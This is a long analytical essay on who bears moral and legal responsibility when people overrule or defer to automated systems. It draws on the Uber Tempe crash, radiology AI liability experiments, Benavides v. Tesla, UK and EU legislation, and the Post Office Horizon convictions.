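Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame for its failures. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the person's expense. Organisations may arrange this on purpose, or it may just happen. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

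A moral crumple zone is someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and the Tempe crash fits this description only in part. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. She broke a rule she knew about and deserved some blame. The idea better fits how Uber was treated. The company designed the braking delay, disabled the Volvo's emergency braking and removed the second person from the car, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

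Blaming Uber more doesn't require blaming Vasquez less, because blame isn't a fixed amount to divide between them. If two people each leave a gate open and a child wanders out through both, each may deserve as much blame as if theirs had been the only gate.

People may also be inclined to blame the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a person and an AI system share moral responsibility for a decision, people shift it onto the person, sometimes even when they are that person. This can be reasonable, since an AI system can't deserve punishment, but it is a mistake if people then overlook the company that built the system.

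*Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) points out that making one person answerable for a machine's mistakes gives that person an incentive to prevent them. This works only if the person is able to prevent them. A safety driver who fears prosecution might put the phone away, but that fear wouldn't enable the driver to stop a car in 4 metres.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely, with two conditions.

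The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises that they are morally responsible for its effects.

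Uber's test car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had a reason to avoid hitting pedestrians, but the software couldn't recognise someone crossing in the middle of the road as a pedestrian on a collision course, and nothing else in the system reliably compensated. The tracing condition is harder to judge. The engineers understood the braking delay but may have regarded avoiding pedestrians as the driver's job. Vasquez knew that she was supposed to take over, but may not have known how little the software would help. If nobody both understood the software's limits and felt responsible for avoiding pedestrians, the car failed this condition too.

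Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter jets out of dives, can take over from an unconscious pilot and still be under meaningful human control, because it responds to reasons that pilots and designers share and its designers knew what it would do. It may be under much more human control than a machine supervised by a bored employee with a stop button.

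The tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons count for more when a driver wants to arrive quickly and a pedestrian wants the car to slow down. An organisation could also appear to satisfy the tracing condition by naming a responsible person who has no real influence. The conditions are probably most useful for finding faults in a design before anyone is hurt.

### Green's case for institutional responsibility

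In a 2022 article, the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they follow bad advice and overrule good advice. Policies meant to protect the public can therefore end up legitimising faulty algorithms. A government can defend such an algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and then blame that official when something goes wrong.

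*Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, describes a related mistake. Policymakers see that an algorithm lacks some ability and add a person to supply it, without considering the new problems that arise when the two work together. The article calls this the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

Green would place more responsibility on the institution that adopts the algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using it and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the agency's case before the algorithm was used. A court that wanted to use a risk score, for example, would have to show that its judges improve on the score when they overrule it. Many courts would find this difficult, because most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did not improve on the score.

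Institutions also meet the knowledge and control conditions for responsibility better than individual caseworkers do. An agency can study thousands of past decisions, change the software, reduce workloads or stop using the system, while a caseworker who sees one file at a time can do almost none of this.

The main danger is that when an institution is responsible, nobody in it feels responsible. A ministry can apologise for a faulty benefits system while every official involved keeps their job. One remedy is to name the official who approves the agency's justification and give that person the power to withdraw the system. This would also help to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because decisions could be traced to the person who chose the machine. Green's approach is therefore compatible with theirs, although Green is much more sceptical that a person at the controls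 adds any protection.

An institution's responsibility doesn't excuse operators who neglect duties they could have carried out. Green's argument is strongest where an organisation asks people to do what the evidence suggests they can't.

### How much a person can answer for

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different jobs. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use an idea from the theory of computation to separate them. They model the machine as a program that can pause to ask a person questions, and count only the questions whose answers can change the result. In trivial monitoring, there are no such questions and the person can only stop the program. In an endpoint action, there is exactly one, at the end. In an involved interaction, there is more than one.

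The table applies these distinctions to a head scan and suggests what a radiologist could fairly answer for in each case.

| Arrangement | How it might work | What the radiologist can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | The software sends its report unless the radiologist blocks it | Failing to block an error they had the time and information to notice |
| Endpoint action | The software offers several possible reports and the radiologist picks one | The choice, given what the software showed them |
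| Involved interaction | The radiologist and the software exchange questions and findings throughout | Their own contributions, so far as anyone can separate them from the software's |

More questions generally give the person more influence and reveal more about how the machine reached its result. But they also make it harder to work out whose contribution caused a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. They still favour involved interaction, because it gives people a better chance of preventing harm.

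"Unavoidable" may be too strong. If the software keeps a record, investigators can sometimes rerun it with one of the person's answers changed and see whether the result differs. This works less well in a long exchange, because a different early answer might have changed the person's later answers.

The number of questions isn't a perfect guide to control either. A person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions in a few minutes, but couldn't choose sensibly from a single list of all 1,048,576 possible results. A radiologist with ten seconds to choose a report may have less control than one who can only block reports but has time to read them.

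Chiodo and colleagues classify Uber's test car as trivial monitoring and describe Vasquez as a scapegoat. They also write that the law didn't hold the company accountable in any form, but they overlook its settlement with the family. In general, they argue that the human shouldn't take all the blame for a failure unless they were malicious or seriously negligent. Prosecutors could reply that watching television while supervising a moving car was seriously negligent. Even then, Chiodo and colleagues hold the designers responsible for building safeguards against such behaviour, which Uber largely failed to do.

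### Military decisions

Armies face the same choice about where to place responsibility, with more lives at stake and often less time. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that humans should make the decisive judgement when they design a weapon system.

Santoro gives the example of a white van seen in a combat zone after intelligence has linked such a van to a threat. An army has to balance the risk of letting an attacker through against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro thinks commanders and political leaders should set that balance beforehand and build it into the system, because a frightened, tired soldier can't set it consistently. If cues such as the van's movements are regular enough to guide a soldier, designers could in principle build them into the system too. People in the field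 would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, but wouldn't second-guess each decision.

Some evidence supports Santoro's doubts about late intervention. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute to decide and wrongly trusted the system. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) describes an experiment on recognising objects in road traffic. People working alone made errors about 15% of the time when they had six to eight seconds and 20% when they had five. The AI alone did better. But recognising objects in traffic is much simpler than judging whether a van is a threat.

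Others want a person to make the decisive judgement at the moment of attack. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each attack, and both can change within minutes. A soldier may see children climb out of the van, something designers may not have taught the system to recognise. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limits on other autonomous weapons so that a person can supervise them and intervene in time.

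A rough calculation suggests that both judgements matter. Suppose 1,000 white vans pass through an area, 10 of them carrying explosives, and the system flags 9 of the dangerous vans (90%) and about 20 of the harmless ones (2%). No soldier looking at a single van could see that most flagged vans are harmless, so the people who set the threshold should answer for that. If soldiers then check each flagged van and clear 60% of the harmless ones and 10% of the dangerous ones, the army would attack about 8 harmless vans instead of 20, and about 8 dangerous ones instead of 9. If the soldiers had only seconds and no information beyond the system's, the check might achieve almost nothing, and it would be unfair to blame them for approving the attack.

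Santoro replies to Sparrow that responsibility extends to everyone who designs, buys, tests and deploys the weapon, but in different degrees. Armies already distinguish between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who followed sound procedures would bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known fault. This account covers most of the cases that worried Sparrow, but it leaves some deaths for which nobody deserves blame. Anyone who agrees with Sparrow that a just war requires someone to answer for every death will regard those deaths as a reason not to use the weapon.

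Current US policy doesn't settle the dispute. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify when people must exercise that judgement. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014 but have not yet agreed on any binding rules.

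## How law assigns liability after a disagreement

Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. It doesn't always match moral blame, since a company can owe money for an accident that nobody could have prevented. Liability rules also affect decisions before anyone is hurt. A doctor who expects to pay for wrongly overruling a machine, but not for wrongly following it, has a reason to follow it.

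### Negligence and the standard of care

Patients who sue a doctor usually claim negligence. According to NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, they must prove that the doctor owed them a duty, that the doctor breached it, that they suffered an injury, and that the breach caused the injury. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done in the same situation. A wrong diagnosis is not negligent in itself, because careful doctors also miss things.

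American courts sometimes judge whether someone was careful enough with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies it to AI. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose software flags a bleed that a radiologist can't see, and the flag has a 6% chance of being right, as in Geneva. A colleague's second look costs $50 and would catch half of such bleeds, and a missed bleed does $500,000 of harm. Then P × L is 0.03 × $500,000 = $15,000, so it would be negligent to skip the second look.

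The formula is less helpful when software detects patterns that no person can see. Htin points out that the burden of checking is practically infinite in such cases, because no amount of effort would let the doctor verify the answer. Htin would place more of the duty on the developer, who can build in warnings for cases unlike the training data, and on the hospital, which can train its staff on the software's failures.

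A doctor can follow or reject advice that turns out to be right or wrong, which gives four combinations.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed it | Usually no injury, so no claim | Doctor may be liable if a competent doctor would have noticed the mistake |
| Doctor rejected it | Doctor may be liable if a competent doctor would have accepted the advice | Usually no injury, so no claim |

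Liability also depends on whether the AI recommended the usual treatment. Doctors who provide the usual treatment are normally safe from liability, even if an unusual one would have worked better. According to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, the law professor Nicholson Price and colleagues concluded in *JAMA* that doctors are legally safest if they use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who did that would get little benefit from an AI whose judgement was better than their own.

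Jurors don't seem to follow this logic entirely. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the usual treatment, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more leniently than doctors who rejected it. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the usual treatment gained no similar protection.

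In some countries, judges rely on court-appointed experts instead of a lay jury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial across countries to test whether the American pattern extends to these legal systems. As its title indicates, their paper, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, concludes that following AI advice can reduce a doctor's liability.

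### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the most relevant experiment on radiologists in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine they were jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Each person read about one of the two cases, in one of five versions, and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided against the radiologist.

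| What jurors read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who missed something the AI had found did worse than radiologists who had no AI. Bernstein told Brown University that the size of the effect surprised the researchers, and suggested that people may think of AI as "magic" that gets everything right.

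The radiologist clearly fared better in the brain-bleed case when jurors were told the AI's error rate, but in the cancer case the differences could have been due to chance. Jurors may have been too lenient about the bleed, because an alarm that is right half the time is a strong reason to look again, much stronger than the Geneva alarms, which were right 6% of the time. Bernstein and colleagues tested only one false-alarm rate. If just 5% of the software's alarms were false, telling the jury so might hurt the radiologist.

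The jurors also knew that the bleed was there. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how this affects ordinary malpractice cases. Even a layperson can see an abnormality once someone has pointed it out, so jurors find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. A correct AI flag probably makes this hindsight bias worse, because the AI did detect the abnormality at the time.

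In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature Health*, the same group tested whether the order of work matters. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result, and found no bleed either time. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided against the radiologist who read once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) against the one who read twice. The 52.9% is close to the result in the earlier experiment when no AI was used.

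The difference of 22 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment can't identify the cause. Jurors may have valued a first reading made without the AI's influence, or they may have rewarded the radiologist for looking twice. A hospital might get the same benefit by having the radiologist look twice after the flag, though it would lose the independent first reading.

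The participants in these experiments judged short written stories. They heard no expert witnesses or opposing lawyers, didn't deliberate with other jurors, and didn't have to decide whether the mistake caused the injury or how much to award. Real verdicts would be hard to study because, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains, most malpractice cases end in private settlements and the rest can take years. The experiments are good evidence that an AI's flag makes a radiologist's miss look worse, but weak evidence of how often a radiologist would lose in court.

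### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. Researcher Grayson Baird told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because disagreeing will count against them if they are wrong. The patient then has to have follow-up tests, which everyone pays for through the cost of healthcare.

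Based on the Geneva figures, if software flags 100 bleeds that the radiologist doesn't see, about six are real. A radiologist who accepts all 100 flags avoids facing a jury over those six, but the other 94 patients get a needless scan or wait longer for treatment. The law distorts the decision only if the radiologist orders more scans than the patients' own interests justify.

Following the machine can be at least as risky as rejecting it. Htin describes social workers who use algorithms in child welfare. People accuse them of ignoring the data if they overrule the algorithm and a child is hurt, and of enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

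### Proposals from doctors, hospitals and developers

In most US states, healthcare providers remain liable when something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI. Anderson sees a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

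Contracts can shift liability further towards doctors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama about software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable, because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This clause protected the developer whether or not the doctors could have spotted the software's mistake.

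In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA says the framework is meant to protect patients and support responsible innovation. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association thinks doctors shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

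According to Tanner, the framework's main principle is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm. Economists and lawyers have long argued similarly that liability for accidents in general should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider". Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also criticizes indemnification clauses, in which a customer promises to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues.

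In November, the month in which it also opposed licensing AI as a physician, the AMA called for new state and federal laws. Bettelheim reports that these would:

- protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended;
- make AI companies carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance;
- make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors if they required the use of a particular product.

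The last proposal is the easiest to defend, because a doctor who has to use a tool can't avoid its risks by choosing another. The first proposal depends heavily on what "as intended" means. If the instructions require doctors to verify every result, a doctor who misses an error arguably hasn't used the product as intended, and so loses protection when it is most needed.

Protection for doctors who follow AI could make defensive medicine worse. A doctor who wrongly follows the AI would be protected, while one who wrongly rejects its advice could still lose a lawsuit. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving the same protection to a doctor who overrules the AI for a sensible reason and records it.

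Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, because hospitals can't easily find faults in systems they can't inspect. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. AdvaMed's position concerns regulation more than lawsuits, but monitoring data could help a patient prove that a product was faulty.

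Each group's position would move costs onto someone else, so none is strong evidence about which rule is best for patients. Some developers may accept a share of those costs anyway. Anderson pointed to Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has bought malpractice insurance.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

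McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the speed Autopilot had set and stopped it from braking. Tesla argued that this made McGee solely responsible. McGee testified to trusting the technology too much and expecting the car to brake for an obstacle. McGee was therefore overriding the car's speed control while wrongly relying on the car to monitor the road.

The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, done too little to keep them attentive, and marketed the system in a way that encouraged overconfidence. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver, McGee, and 33% on Tesla.

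Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed amount, so the jury had to divide it. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal, so the award may not be final.

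The outcome was very different from that of the Uber crash in Tempe, where only the safety driver faced criminal charges. The Tesla jury blamed the driver most but also held Tesla partly responsible, so the driver did not become a moral crumple zone for the company. Other juries don't have to follow this verdict, and it doesn't change the basic rule that a driver who uses a driver-assistance system must still supervise it.

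### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes that rule in Great Britain for cars the government authorises as self-driving. To be authorised, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must also aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Each authorised car has an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving that occur while the car is driving itself. Regulators can instead fine the company, require changes or withdraw the car's authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information.

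The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and the condition of the car. The car can also signal the user to take over, and a user who ignores the signal can lose the immunity once the time allowed for the handover has passed.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim of a crash first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim therefore doesn't have to work out whether the car or a person was at fault.

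The Act makes it much safer, legally, to leave the car in control than to take over. If the car hits someone while driving itself, the user isn't prosecuted for the driving. If the user takes control because of an imagined danger and hits someone, a court judges them as a driver. This makes sense only if the car is safe without supervision, which is why the authorisation test is important. Uber's test car in Tempe couldn't have passed it, because its design relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency. A supervised system such as Autopilot doesn't qualify for the immunity either.

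The government aims to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A revised EU directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer must compensate people for injuries and certain other losses caused by a defective product, even if it took all reasonable care. This is strict liability, which, unlike negligence, doesn't require the victim to show that anyone was careless.

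Victims have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect. Suppose bleed-detection software misses a bleed, the radiologist accepts the result and the patient is harmed. One miss doesn't prove a defect, since nobody can expect such software to find every bleed. The patient would have a better case if the software began missing bleeds after a faulty update, or missed far more than its maker had disclosed.

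Patients rarely have the technical records to prove this, so a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Htin highlights another presumption, for cases in which technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove how an AI system caused harm. The victim must still show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is at least likely, and the manufacturer can then rebut the presumption with evidence.

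Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, so a clause like the one in the Alabama case wouldn't defeat a patient's claim for a defect. The manufacturer owes the patient just as much if someone else, such as a careless radiologist, contributed to the harm, but it can try to recover part of the money from the radiologist or hospital afterwards.

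If the software correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it, the directive helps the patient much less. The software worked, so the patient would usually have to sue the radiologist or hospital under national law. The manufacturer might still be liable if, for instance, the software displayed its warning so badly that users regularly missed it.

### The Post Office Horizon cases

Courts sometimes have to choose between a person's testimony and a machine's output. This went badly wrong in England with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Horizon, which was ordinary software rather than AI, recorded transactions from 1999 at thousands of branches, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded that sub-postmasters repay the money, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud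 or false accounting. By 2015, courts across the UK had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, argued that it was becoming impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. A defendant could challenge the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence of Horizon's faults.

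The Post Office accused Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's faults, but the trial went ahead. In 2010 a judge sentenced Misra, who was pregnant, to 15 months in prison. Civil courts trusted Horizon too. In 2007 a High Court judge rejected Lee Castleton's argument that Horizon had created a shortfall of about £26,000 at a branch in Yorkshire. He also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 and went bankrupt.

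In 2019, after hearing extensive technical evidence, another High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and found that the Post Office had withheld evidence. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2024, and Scotland passed a similar law.

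As with the Patriot's missile alarms, a very low error rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, for a total of 120,000 balances a year. If the computer wrongly shows a shortfall in one of every 10,000 balances, 12 innocent people are accused each year. If another 12 people really do steal, half of the accusations are false, although the computer is right 99.99% of the time. A court should therefore ask how often the shortfalls the computer reports are real, rather than how often the computer is right overall.

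In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption, and the consultation closed that April. The ministry suggested focusing on evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out routine digital material such as text messages and photographs. Without that exclusion, having to prove that every phone worked properly could slow down thousands of ordinary cases.

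Before deciding whether to trust a computer's output, a court could require whoever relies on it to disclose the software's known faults and error logs. The EU directive does something similar for product claims by creating a presumption against a company that withholds evidence. In the Horizon cases, by contrast, the presumption favoured the organisation that had the evidence.

### Who pays for each kind of mistake

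The table shows who is likely to bear the cost when someone wrongly overrules a machine (a wrong override) or wrongly follows it (a wrong deferral).

| Rules | Wrong override | Wrong deferral |
|---|---|---|
| US medical negligence | Doctor or hospital, if the decision was careless | Usually also the doctor or hospital, though jurors may be more lenient |
| AMA proposals | Doctor or hospital, if the decision was careless | Developer, or the organisation that required the tool |
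| US driver assistance, as in Benavides | Mainly the driver | Driver, with a share for a manufacturer whose design or warnings were defective |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The person who took over, judged as a driver | Insurer pays the victim, and the authorised company faces penalties |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Usually outside the directive, so national negligence law applies | Manufacturer, if the software was defective |
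| English presumption in the Horizon cases | The Post Office, if a court wrongly rejected a real shortfall | The accused sub-postmaster |

The jury experiments allow a rough estimate of how such rules could affect a doctor's choice. Suppose a doctor wants only to avoid losing in court, and would lose 72.9% of cases after a wrong override and 50.0% after a wrong deferral. If q is the chance that the machine is wrong, overruling it is safer for the doctor when

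(1 − q) × 72.9 < q × 50.0

which means that q must be above about 59%. Someone who wanted only to be right would overrule the machine whenever q was above 50%. If reading the scan first lowered the 72.9% to 52.9%, the threshold would fall to about 51%. These numbers come from stories about missed bleeds and assume that patients are equally likely to sue after either mistake, so they can only illustrate the incentive.

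If the law fully protected doctors who wrongly deferred to a machine, but not those who wrongly overruled it, doctors would never be legally safer overruling the machine, however likely it was to be wrong. Such a rule might be acceptable for a self-driving car that has proved safe without supervision. But some hospitals keep radiologists partly to catch their software's mistakes, and the rule would discourage radiologists from doing that part of their job.
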